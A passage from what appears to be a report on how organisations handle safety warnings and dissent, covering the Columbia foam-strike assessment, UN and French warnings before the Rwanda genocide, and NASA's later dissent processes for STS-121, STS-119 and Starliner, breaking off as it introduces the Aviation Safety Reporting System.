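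The Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. For the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees, but the team judged that the panel would hold because foam is lighter than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgment, which turned out to be wrong.

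The team presented its results on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the flight. So many people came that some stood in the hallway. One slide had a title suggesting that the test data were "conservative", meaning they overstated the damage. The fact that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests appeared only at the bottom of the slide. Tufte, who had also criticised Thiokol's charts, proposed a title to the effect that the models were irrelevant.

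That briefing took 40 minutes. An hour later McCormack summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. He said there was a lot of uncertainty, but when Ham asked whether the damage would just mean replacing tiles after landing, he agreed. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the recordings show Ham rushing towards a conclusion she had already reached. Mission Control had told the crew the night before that there was no concern. The official minutes of the managers' meeting left out the foam strike.

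But McCormack's reassuring conclusion came from the team itself, which had found no threat to the flight. Rocha reported the same result for the last scenario on 26 January, and the next day he and several other engineers told a manager that they agreed, though most still wanted pictures. The team's assessment "was wrong", according to the NASA presentation. The engineers were right that they did not know enough, but that is harder to press on a busy manager than a prediction of disaster.

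### The managers' account

Ham said publicly that she had not known the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures. This may be partly true, since Rocha's email went to engineering managers and the people Ham asked denied having a requirement for them. But in the Board's reconstruction, Austin told her that White had asked for pictures because his staff on the team were concerned. The Board criticised managers for trying to find out who wanted the pictures instead of whether they would help.

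After the accident, other managers argued that engineers had a duty to tell them about safety concerns. The Board replied that managers had an equal or greater duty to give engineers a way to do so, and that managers had failed to hear the concerns partly because they did not ask.

Shortly after the cancellation, Ham emailed Austin and another manager to ask whether they could say that foam was too light to endanger a shuttle. Austin's reply began with "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. But Schomburg expected only a shallow gouge in a few tiles, and the managers relied on his opinion even though he was not an expert on the panels.

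Ham was also thinking about the next launch, which she was helping to manage. A serious foam problem would have delayed it and threatened a February 2004 deadline for the space station. On 21 January she wrote that the case for flying after the October strike "was lousy then and still is". The Board thought the deadline may have subtly influenced how managers handled Columbia, which seems fair, though nobody can show that it decided the matter.

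The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected Feynman's comparison of such decisions to Russian roulette, because a person playing roulette knows that death may be imminent. The board thought that managers before both accidents honestly believed the risk was small. This view is close to Vaughan's theory of Challenger but doesn't independently support it, because Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the board's report, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

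### Whether NASA could have saved the crew

Ham told the Mission Management Team on 21 January that there was not much they could do about any damage. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told senators in May 2003 it was "inconceivable" that the inquiry would conclude that NASA could have done nothing. The Board had NASA work out what it could have done if astronauts had gone outside on the fifth day of the flight and found the hole.

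The better option was a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, which NASA was already preparing for a launch on 1 March. Ground crews working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February, when they would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air. They would then have crossed to Atlantis in spacesuits. The Board called this "challenging but feasible". The rescue would have required nearly everything to go right, and Atlantis would have faced the same risk from foam.

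The alternative was for the astronauts to stuff the hole with metal scavenged from the cabin, held in place by a bag of water that would freeze. NASA could not tell whether the repair would survive re-entry, and even if it did, the crew would have had to bail out before landing.

These plans could work only if NASA confirmed the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. Ham cancelled the requests that day, so pictures arriving afterwards might have come too late. The five-day delay in handling Page's request may have mattered as much as the cancellation.

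### Silence without recorded retaliation

When investigators asked members of the Debris Assessment Team why they had not been more vocal, the members said that anyone who raised contrary views about shuttle safety would be singled out for possible ridicule by peers and managers. In the Mission Management Team's meetings, people felt pressure to keep quiet unless the discussion turned to their specialty, and even then to be brief.

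Two landing-gear specialists, Bob Daugherty at NASA's Langley centre and Carlisle Campbell at Johnson, worried that Columbia might have to land on two flat tyres. Nobody had formally asked them to study this, so they looked into running simulations after hours. Daugherty found that such a landing would be survivable but very serious. He sent his favourable results to a wide group of engineers, but the worst ones only to his managers and a few others. None of this reached the Mission Management Team. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed "distance and rank" for keeping such concerns among colleagues.

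NASA's safety staff, whose job was to question decisions like these, attended the meetings but were largely silent. Their offices depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding and lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's top safety official, deferred to the shuttle managers when a colleague raised the subject of pictures with him.

The Board's account of the flight does not mention anyone being fired, demoted or threatened for asking for pictures. The worst reactions it describes are fairly mild. A NASA liaison officer asked the military to insist on official channels in future. When the Boeing analysts asked why they were working so hard if managers already thought the damage was minor, Schomburg told them they were new and would learn from the exercise. Rocha was still an engineer at Johnson eight years later, when he presented *Accident Case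 Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011) at a NASA forum. These facts don't rule out less visible harm, since the Board was not investigating what happened to people's careers.

This evidence suggests that the engineers held back because they feared the consequences and respected the chain of command, rather than because NASA had retaliated against them. Their fears may have been exaggerated, but it is hard to know because few of them pressed the managers very far. An organisation where everyone expects ridicule and keeps quiet will have hardly any retaliation on record.

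## Warnings before the Rwanda genocide at the United Nations and in France

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of about 800,000 people, most of them from the country's Tutsi minority. Officials at the United Nations and in the French government had received warnings. Three months before the genocide began, General Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian commander of the UN's peacekeepers in Rwanda, reported that a militia might be preparing to exterminate the Tutsi of Kigali, the capital. His superiors forbade him to seize the militia's weapons. In France, General Jean Varret had reported a similar threat in 1990 and later lost his post. The main account of the UN's part comes from an independent inquiry it commissioned in 1999, led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden.

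### A small force with a narrow mandate

In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led by Tutsi exiles, invaded Rwanda from Uganda. France backed the Hutu-dominated government of President Juvénal Habyarimana. In August 1993 the government and the RPF signed a peace agreement at Arusha in Tanzania. They agreed to form a transitional government together and asked for an international force whose tasks would include helping to recover illegal weapons.

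A UN team led by Dallaire went to Rwanda that month and estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops. Officials in New York did not think the Security Council would agree to so many, and asked for 2,548. The United States had suggested a symbolic 100. When the Council set up the mission in October, it left the recovery of weapons out of the mandate. The peacekeepers were to contribute to Kigali's security within a weapons-free area "established by the parties", and officials in New York later relied heavily on that phrase.

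Dallaire's team had planned the force without seeing a report by Bacre Waly Ndiaye, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN Commission on Human Rights and had visited Rwanda in April 1993. The report came out a week after the Arusha agreement. Ndiaye found that attackers had singled out most of their victims only because they were Tutsi. He did not feel able to say yet whether this was genocide, but he cited the Genocide Convention and recommended steps to prevent more massacres. The Carlsson inquiry found that the main UN officials seemed to have largely ignored him. Dallaire told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered the size of the force if he had known about the report. New York might have cut a larger estimate too, but the report would have given the planners a reason to prepare for massacres, and they had no plan for what to do if the peace failed.

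In November Dallaire sent UN headquarters draft rules on when his troops could use force. One paragraph allowed them to use "all available means" to stop ethnically or politically motivated crimes such as executions. Headquarters never formally replied. Dallaire took the silence as approval, but another senior officer in the mission told the inquiry that he thought the rules were unrealistic and ignored them.

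### The cable of 11 January 1994

On 10 January an opposition politician put Dallaire's officers in touch with a man who said he trained the Interahamwe, the militia of Habyarimana's party. Dallaire reported the man's claims to New York that night in an *outgoing code cable* (1994) dated 11 January. The informant said the militia had 1,700 trained men scattered around Kigali and planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would pull out. He said he had orders to register every Tutsi in the city and suspected that this was "for their extermination". He also said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He offered to lead the peacekeepers to at least 135 weapons if they protected him, his wife and his children.

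Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance only about protecting the informant, which was also the subject of the cable. The possible extermination therefore appeared in the sixth paragraph of what looked like a request about one man's safety. Dallaire also wrote that he had reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and could not rule out a trap.

Dallaire's warning reached the people running his mission within hours, whereas the objections to launching Challenger never reached the NASA officials in charge of the launch. Dallaire sent his warning to General Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, who shared it with the leaders of the peacekeeping department. Kofi Annan headed the department, and his deputy, Iqbal Riza, handled Rwanda from day to day. That evening Riza replied in Annan's name that the peacekeepers should do nothing, not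 even reconnaissance, until they had clear guidance.

Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the mission's civilian head, replied the next day. He wrote that Prime Minister-designate Faustin Twagiramungu, the politician who had arranged the contact, had total confidence in the informant. Booh-Booh added that the informant had only 24 to 48 hours before he had to hand out the weapons, and that Dallaire would call off the raid at the first sign of undue risk.

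UN headquarters in New York still refused. In *The UN's response* (1994), again under Annan's name, it told the two men that the raid "clearly goes beyond the mandate". If they were convinced that the informant was "absolutely reliable", they should tell the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States, then take the information to Habyarimana. They should assume that he knew nothing about it, and ask him to stop the militia and report back within 48 hours. Headquarters said that they could not protect the informant and that the "overriding consideration" was to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force.

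So even a conversation with the president required absolute confidence in the source. This was a strange standard for a police matter, let alone a possible massacre, and Dallaire and Booh-Booh held the meeting without that confidence. Habyarimana denied knowing about the militia's activities and promised to investigate. The Carlsson inquiry noted that Dallaire had complained to Habyarimana only a week earlier about weapons going to his supporters, so New York had little reason to think he was unaware. Booh-Booh thought the approach had been a good one, but he also passed on a report that the president of Habyarimana's party had responded by speeding up the distribution of weapons. Habyarimana never told the UN what he had done.

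The UN also lost information by refusing to protect the informant. *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014), which draws on mission records and evidence from the UN's war crimes tribunal for Rwanda, reports that peacekeepers met him at least four more times. On 12 and 13 January he showed them weapons at four sites, including the ruling party's headquarters. But when they asked for the lists of Tutsi he claimed to have drawn up, he asked where his security was, and he never produced the lists. He disappeared after a meeting on 10 February.

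### Why headquarters refused

Riza explained the decision in an interview with the American television programme Frontline, published as *Iqbal Riza*. The warning came from a single source whom Dallaire was unsure about. Gunmen in Somalia had also recently killed 24 Pakistani soldiers serving with the UN and then, in October 1993, 18 Americans. Riza said that his reaction was "Not Somalia, again," that the Americans had been trying to recover arms, much as Dallaire wanted to, and that their deaths had led to the collapse of the mission.

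Riza also argued that the Council had told the peacekeepers to help the two parties keep weapons out of Kigali, not to recover weapons on their own. The UN has no army, so it relies on troops that governments lend for particular tasks. Riza feared that governments would withdraw their troops if officials in New York expanded those tasks.

Dallaire read the mandate differently. At the end of January he sent New York a long memorandum quoting the part of the Arusha agreement that allowed peacekeepers to help recover illegal weapons. But the Council had deliberately given the force a weaker role than the agreement did. The Carlsson inquiry saw no reason to criticise New York's reading of the mandate, and the inquiry seems right given the mandate's wording.

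But if the mandate did not allow what Dallaire thought necessary, New York could have asked the Council to change it. The inquiry had no evidence that anyone put the problem to the Council this way, even though the requests continued. On 2 February Booh-Booh reported nightly grenade attacks and political and ethnic killings, and asked to start operations against known arms caches. Headquarters answered that the force should stick to monitoring. Later that month it questioned another of Dallaire's proposals, and he warned that "any spark" could have catastrophic consequences. Belgium's foreign minister also asked for a stronger mandate, and the inquiry found no sign that the Secretariat seriously considered the request.

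Nobody can test whether the raid would have helped. It might have deterred the militia, or it might have led to a gunfight that ended the mission, as Riza feared. Riza also pointed out that killers across the country mostly used machetes and clubs. The inquiry agreed that 135 guns could not have determined the outcome, but thought the refusal had signalled to the extremists that the UN would not act firmly against them.

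### What the Security Council heard

Annan and Riza did not tell Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali or the Security Council about the cable. Boutros-Ghali's office had a copy, but he said that nobody showed it to him until later. UN headquarters had instructed Dallaire and Booh-Booh to warn Habyarimana that the information would go to the Council if there was any violence in Kigali. By early February there had been a lot of violence, but nobody had informed the Council, which the Carlsson inquiry considered a serious mistake. The first reference to the cable that the inquiry found was a veiled one in a report to the Council on 31 May, nearly eight weeks into the genocide.

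The inquiry also described more routine filtering of information before it reached the Council. Boutros-Ghali rarely attended the Council's consultations and sent a representative instead, so the staff who worked on Rwanda had little direct contact with its members. In March, Booh-Booh asked for 48 more military observers in his draft for a report to the Council, but the request was missing from the final version. Officials also became more reluctant to share sensitive information with the Council because Rwanda had joined it in January.

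A briefing would probably not have led to action. France and the United States, which could both veto any decision, had already heard the informant's claims from Dallaire and Booh-Booh in Kigali. American records obtained by Dobbs show that the Clinton administration was unwilling to take risks in Rwanda after Somalia. It hinted that the UN might withdraw if the Rwandans did not carry out their agreement. Boutros-Ghali made the same threat to Habyarimana's government, though the informant had said that the extremists wanted the peacekeepers gone.

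Still, the Council had 15 members, and once the genocide began, several of the smaller countries argued for a stronger force. They had relied on the Secretariat and human rights groups for information. UN officials guessed what the powerful members would refuse and did not ask for it, so those members did not have to refuse in front of the others.

On 6 April someone shot down Habyarimana's plane, killing him, and the massacres began within hours. The next day Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent and lobbied for the whole mission to leave. On 21 April the Council voted to reduce the mission to a minimal force. The Carlsson inquiry thought that 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least limit the killing. Riza thought it would have taken a much larger and better-equipped force.

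UN headquarters repeatedly overruled Dallaire but left him in command, and he stayed in Rwanda throughout the genocide. Annan later became Secretary-General, with Riza as his chief of staff, and appointed the Carlsson inquiry.

### How clearly the cable foretold genocide

People often call Dallaire's message the "genocide fax", though the word genocide does not appear in it. The informant was Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, a former driver who had become a go-between for the ruling party and its militia. His mother and wife were Tutsi. His bosses suspected him of selling the militia's weapons to rebels in Burundi, and he joined the RPF shortly before the genocide. Dobbs concluded that Turatsinze had exaggerated his importance and misled the peacekeepers on several points. Some of his claims proved much more accurate than others.

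| Turatsinze's claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The militia was storing weapons in Kigali | Peacekeepers saw weapons at four sites within three days |
| The army was training the militia | The tribunal agreed |
| The militia meant to kill Belgians so that Belgium would leave | Soldiers killed ten Belgians on 7 April, and Belgium left |
| He had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali | The tribunal was sceptical, because other evidence pointed to lists of suspected RPF collaborators |
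| The army had given him commando training | The tribunal found this incorrect |

The tribunal's judges were not convinced that the weapons and training were meant for extermination, since the army also expected a new war with the RPF. They added that the fact that the predictions came true in April did not by itself prove that the information had been reliable in January.

Opinions differed at the time too. The French embassy in Kigali called the information serious and plausible, but thought it might be a trick to discredit Habyarimana. A Belgian intelligence analyst dismissed the reports of weapons caches, even though peacekeepers had already seen some of the caches. Twagiramungu, who had vouched for Turatsinze in 1994, called him a "little bandit" three years later, after falling out with the RPF.

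Dallaire did not consistently predict genocide either. In early March, according to the Carlsson inquiry, he discounted suggestions that a recent round of killings was ethnically motivated. After the plane crash, he and Booh-Booh concentrated on restoring the ceasefire while the militia hunted down Tutsi civilians. Riza told Frontline that everyone was preoccupied with forming a government, and that nobody saw the violence as part of a planned genocide.

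Riza's account is believable, but it excuses little. The cable was not the only evidence. Ndiaye had written about the risk of genocide in 1993, and in January 1994 Dallaire described two earlier massacres that he believed organised killers had carried out and could repeat anywhere in the country. The inquiry found that there had been clear signs in early 1994 that mass killings were being planned. The strength of evidence needed also depended on the decision. A shaky source was a reason to hesitate before sending lightly armed soldiers on a dangerous raid, but telling the Council about the source, including the doubts, would have put no soldiers at risk.

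### General Varret's warning in France

Varret headed France's military cooperation mission from October 1990 to April 1993. The mission was part of the Ministry of Cooperation and supplied training, equipment and about 800 military advisers, mainly to African governments. Colonel René Galinié represented it in Kigali, where he had been France's defence attaché since August 1988, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information sur le Rwanda* (1998). Galinié had good local sources, and Varret soon shared his fears about Rwanda's future.

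In November 1990 Colonel Rwagafilita of the Rwandan gendarmerie, a military police force, asked Varret for weapons, saying he wanted to help the army deal with the Tutsi. In the version in *Pour la première fois, un général reconnaît la « faute » de la France* (Servenay, 2019), he said "we will wipe them out". In a newspaper article, *Rwanda : « Pourquoi j'ai décidé, en 1993, de quitter l'armée »* (2021), Varret wrote that he was horrified and went straight to Habyarimana. He also reported the conversations to his superiors, who did nothing.

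Varret was able to limit some French help himself. He told a parliamentary hearing, recorded in *Audition du Général Jean Varret* (1998), that the Rwandan gendarmerie had asked France to train it in criminal investigation. He sent only two instructors because he had realised that the investigations amounted to hunting Tutsi. France also refused some of the listening and radio equipment that the gendarmerie wanted. But the number of French advisers and trainers in Rwanda still rose from 30 to 100 by 1992, while the Rwandan army grew from 15,000 to 40,000 men.

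In May 1992 Varret went to Kigali after hearing rumours, which he could not confirm, that some French trainers were doing more than training. He warned them that he would punish anyone who overstepped the mission. He later learned that these instructions "were not the right ones" and that he no longer commanded the training teams. When the committee's chairman asked who had told him this, Varret said the message came from his minister, through people he could no longer remember. The commander of France's military operation in Rwanda took over the teams in February or March 1993, and Varret left his post that April.

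In 1998 the only reason he gave was "different points of view" on how to manage military cooperation with Rwanda. In 2021 he wrote that in late 1992 he had been preparing for a fourth year in the job at his superiors' request, but that they then pushed him out before the end of his third. He left the army because he disagreed with French policy and had failed to get a hearing. His successor, Huchon, held the post until October 1995 and had previously been a deputy on the president's military staff, at the centre of the policy Varret objected to.

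Parts of this have less sinister explanations. The RPF had launched a new offensive in February 1993, so putting all French soldiers in Rwanda under one commander made some military sense. A new government took office in Paris at the end of March, and a member of the parliamentary committee remarked that new governments often reorganise posts. Neither point explains why someone had told Varret that his instructions were wrong.

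### What the Duclert Commission established

In 2019 President Macron asked 14 historians, led by Vincent Duclert, to examine the French archives. The Duclert Commission's *France, Rwanda and the Tutsi* (2021) concluded that France had "remained blind to the preparation" of the genocide but had not been complicit in it, according to Africanews' *Report asserts the role of France in Rwanda's 1994 genocide* (2021). Mediapart, a French news site, reported that the historians found political, institutional and intellectual failures that reinforced one another.

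The commission also examined how the president's staff dealt with inconvenient officials. In October 1990 Huchon had sent Galinié a fax asking for "evidence" of foreign aggression, with the word in quotation marks. In a passage reproduced by France Génocide Tutsi, an online archive, the commission asked whether Huchon knew there was no proof of Uganda's involvement and wanted Galinié to manufacture some, but it did not answer the question. *Génocide des Tutsi, un rapport nécessaire mais insuffisant* (2021), a critique by the French Human Rights League (LDH), quotes the commission's more general finding of acts of intimidation and attempts to remove officials. The League thought the commission had left several other matters unexamined, including what French soldiers and mercenaries did in Rwanda during the genocide.

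Varret wrote that officials had gradually sidelined him by bypassing normal procedures, as the commission described. But the commission's finding about intimidation was general and does not establish why Varret lost his job. Varret said he had passed on Rwagafilita's threat in a report, which the commission never found. He noted that some documents from the period had never reached the archives.

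Varret reported the threat in 1990, kept his post for more than two years, and was invited to stay longer. He lost the post only after he tried to restrain the French trainers. It therefore seems likely that he was removed for obstructing a policy the president's staff wanted, rather than for the warning, although the warning was a large part of why he obstructed it. The genocide was still a year away in April 1993, so his superiors could not have been punishing him for being right about it.

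### Sri Lanka and Myanmar

The Carlsson inquiry recommended better early warning, a plan to prevent genocide, and fuller information for the Security Council. It noted that the Secretariat had already changed how it briefed the Council. Two later reviews suggest that the improvements were too limited.

In 2012 a panel led by Charles Petrie, a former UN official, reviewed the UN's conduct in the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war, which ended in 2009 after government forces shelled areas crowded with civilians. UN staff had collected casualty figures, but senior officials were reluctant to publish them or to say plainly that the government was responsible for most of the deaths. They worried about losing access for aid workers, and many did not see preventing the killing as part of their job. The panel found that UN headquarters had told governments what it thought they wanted to hear.

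The UN responded in 2013 with Human Rights up Front, an initiative meant to get all staff to treat signs of mass abuse as their concern and raise them early. Four years later, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Gert Rosenthal, a Guatemalan diplomat, reviewed the UN's response in 2019 and found a systemic failure. UN officials had plenty of information about the danger, but they had disagreed for years about whether to criticise the government publicly or press it privately, and no senior leader had settled the argument. As in Rwanda, the Security Council was divided, and its members gave the UN's staff little backing for a firmer approach.

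## Reporting systems in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear regulation

After Columbia, NASA gave engineers a way to take a safety objection past the managers running a flight. Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes and near misses to an organisation that cannot punish them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, has a procedure for staff who think the agency has made a mistake.

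| | NASA's formal dissent | Aviation Safety Reporting System | NRC's differing professional opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A technical official outside the project's management | Analysts at NASA | A review panel, usually of three people |
| Who must answer | More and more senior officials, up to the head of NASA | Nobody | A senior manager, in writing |
| What protects the reporter | A ban on retribution | Confidentiality and limited immunity from penalties | A ban on retaliation |

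### NASA's second chain of command

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA first planned to give such engineers formal warrants, but then chose a system closer to the one its Goddard centre in Maryland already used. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains the result to Goddard engineers. Each project has a manager, but its lead engineer and safety officer also answer to "technical authorities" outside the project, who enforce technical standards. A third chain of authorities covers health. Under NASA's 2023 governance policy, the agency appoints and funds these officials separately from the projects they oversee. The chains meet only near the top, under the Associate Administrator and the Administrator.

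NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to run its own tests and analyses. Before the Columbia accident, the safety staff lacked the means to check what the shuttle programme told them.

An engineer who thinks a decision is wrong, and important enough for someone more senior to review, can take a formal dissent to a technical authority. The two sides agree on what the dispute is about, each sets out the risks as it sees them, and an official decides. An engineer who still disagrees can appeal as far as the Administrator.

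Hyde and colleagues call the dissent process "data-driven" and expect the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. Rodney Rocha might have struggled to provide one, since his team wanted pictures of Columbia because it had too little data. Technical authorities also have to make sure that someone collects the necessary data, and to look for people who disagree before anyone files a dissent, but Rocha had no such help in 2003. According to Hyde and colleagues, the most common problem is that a programme accepts a risk, some engineers keep objecting, and nobody files a dissent that would force a resolution.

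### STS-121: a recorded objection, overruled

In June 2006 NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery on STS-121. The external tank had 37 small foam ramps covering brackets on its surface, and engineers feared that foam would break off them and hit the shuttle, as foam had hit Columbia. At the flight readiness review, where NASA decides whether a shuttle can fly, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese voted against launching. O'Connor had earlier deferred to the shuttle's managers over pictures of Columbia.

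Propulsion engineers from three NASA centres agreed with them, rating the risk as "probable" and unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category.

Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. The Bush administration wanted NASA to finish the space station and retire the shuttle by 2010, and Griffin thought this was possible only if the agency took some risks with the programme, as Spaceflight Now reported. Griffin and the two objectors agreed that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, because the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue flight if foam damaged Discovery. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said that they would have redesigned the ramps first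 but believed the crew could return safely.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely. This is weak evidence about who was right. The propulsion engineers had warned that a catastrophe could easily happen over the life of the programme, so they too would have expected one flight to succeed.

The objections reached the decision-maker much more effectively than those before the Challenger launch, though. The person who made the decision knew who disagreed and why, and gave reasons in public. Neither objector seems to have suffered for it. O'Connor was still safety chief in 2009, and Scolese became NASA's acting Administrator that year. But the procedure gave them no veto, and they had softened their position by accepting that the launch could go ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called the decision to fly after such a finding unprecedented,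 so there was no record of what an Administrator would do if the safety chief thought the crew might die.

### STS-119: three reviews and a delay

A test in 2009 had a different result. In November 2008, a piece had broken off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas in the shuttle Endeavour, which nobody had seen happen in flight before. A loose fragment might puncture a pipe, and Discovery, due to launch on STS-119 on 19 February, used the same kind of valve. NASA had only 12 valves certified for flight, and the manufacturer no longer made them.

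*Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article in NASA's own magazine, gives the fullest account. At the first readiness review, on 3 February, engineers said they did not understand the gas flow well enough to estimate the chance of another break. NASA postponed the launch and ordered more tests. The valves were hard to inspect because microscopes could find small cracks only after the part was polished, and polishing it voided its certification.

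The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours. The shuttle programme recommended accepting the risk and flying with the valves already installed, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009), but several people came intending to dissent. During the meeting an engineer, Gene Grush, got a phone call from a test site and had to tell the room that the fragments fired at the pipes in testing were made of the wrong material. They were too soft, so the encouraging results no longer showed a safety margin.

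Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, then described how a delay would affect the space station and the shuttle schedule. A Russian flight to the station was due on 26 March, and if Discovery had not flown by the middle of the month, NASA would have to rethink later launches too. Some attendees thought Gerstenmaier was pressing them to approve the flight, while others thought they needed this information. He gave the groups 40 minutes to confer, then polled each one. Engineering, safety and some centre directors said no. Harwood (2009), in *Shuttle launch put on hold*, reported that senior managers left the meeting without setting a launch date.

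Thiokol's engineers had no vote on the night before Challenger's launch. At the STS-119 review, engineers and safety staff could vote, and the people who wanted to fly had to make the case for launching.

The delay also produced a reliable way to find cracks without polishing. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried an electrical method that others had dismissed because the probe was too big for the valve. It showed promise, and colleagues with better equipment made it reliable. By the third review, on 6 March, nearly everyone expected to agree, and NASA approved a launch on 11 March. An unrelated leak delayed Discovery until 15 March, and the flight went well.

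The valve problem delayed Discovery by 20 days. Nobody can say whether the delay saved the shuttle, as is usual when a warning is heeded. Kohut and Cohen present this as a success, as one would expect from a NASA magazine, but the details support them. Joyce Seriale-Grush, a participant, told a colleague afterwards that people had listened, and that "It didn't always used to be that way."

### Starliner: the same rules under more pressure

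In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Five thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a while the capsule could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, could safely come home in the capsule. NASA brought it back empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX flight the following March.

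In February 2026 NASA released a 312-page investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule, based partly on 66 interviews. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Robert Lund had described the same reversal of the burden of proof after the 1986 Challenger accident. People remembered yelling in meetings, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

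NASA's technical authorities were among those who felt ignored. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators as writing that leaders of the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office responsible for Starliner, seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone. This led to "organizational silence", and more senior officials had to step in to get additional data analysed. One interviewee recalled people asking "Why bother?" Roberto, who also studied the Columbia accident, saw much the same pattern there.

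The reasons had a lot to do with the programme's survival. NASA wanted a second company that could fly astronauts, so it would not depend on SpaceX. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter to staff (*Message from Jared Isaacman*, 2026) that witnesses routinely thought the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Concern for the programme's reputation also influenced a decision not to declare a mishap after the flight, even though the cost was about 100 times the threshold for the most serious category. The programme at first investigated itself.

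Still, the cautious side won the most important argument, and the capsule's empty flight home gave that side some support. A thruster in the crew's part of the capsule failed on the way down, leaving no backup, and investigators concluded that losing one more would have killed anyone on board. The thruster belonged to a different set from the one argued over that summer, and the capsule landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived. But the flight came closer to disaster than its landing suggested, and investigators could see that only because NASA had the flight data. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported that astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028.

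The complaints that Roberto and The Space Review quote are about people being ignored or shouted at, rather than fired or demoted. A ban on retribution does little to prevent that. The trouble may also have been hard to see from outside NASA. Tribou reports in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that the independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel commended NASA's handling of the flight in early 2025. By December the panel was arguing that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after docking, which would have made it clearer who had the authority to decide. According to NASA's summary, the panel's next annual report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

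### Changes to technical authority in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 current and former NASA employees protested against cuts at the agency, and raised concerns about suggested changes to technical authority, in Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*. They addressed it to the interim Administrator, Sean Duffy, as the last step in the chain of technical authority, and quoted NASA's policy that dissent should meet "no suppression or retribution". KVIA, a Texas television station, counted 131 public signatures and 156 anonymous ones. That more than half signed anonymously suggests they did not want to rely on the policy they quoted, though in a year of job cuts they may have had other reasons to withhold their names.

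In May 2026 Isaacman made Amit Kshatriya, the Associate Administrator, NASA's chief engineer as well. NASA said this would protect "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". Kshatriya has more power than most chief engineers. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026), the directorates that run missions also report directly to Isaacman under the same reorganisation. But in 2006 Scolese could object as chief engineer without also being the agency's second or third most senior manager. Someone who holds both jobs has to weigh the schedule and the engineering together, and an engineer appealing up the technical chain reaches general management one step sooner.

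### How far NASA's design suits a company

A company could formally copy most of this by giving safety staff their own managers and budget, requiring a written answer to each objection, and polling the groups separately before a decision. These measures would help more when a warning never reaches the chief executive than when the chief executive hears it and rejects it.

NASA is also subject to outside scrutiny that a company would find hard to reproduce. Congress can call the NASA Administrator to testify, the safety panel reports every year, and both O'Connor and Scolese explained their votes to reporters. In a private company, safety staff would usually be objecting to the person who funds them, and the company can keep the dispute private.

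NASA also had no competitor on the two shuttle flights. Waiting 20 days for STS-119 was inconvenient, but no other company would have taken NASA's place at the space station. On Starliner, a NASA office felt it had to preserve one of its two suppliers, and the engineers had a much harder time. Three cases cannot establish that competition was the reason, since Starliner also had confused lines of authority and some people who disliked each other. But a frontier lab racing to release a model is more like the Starliner programme than the shuttle programme of 2009.

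### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

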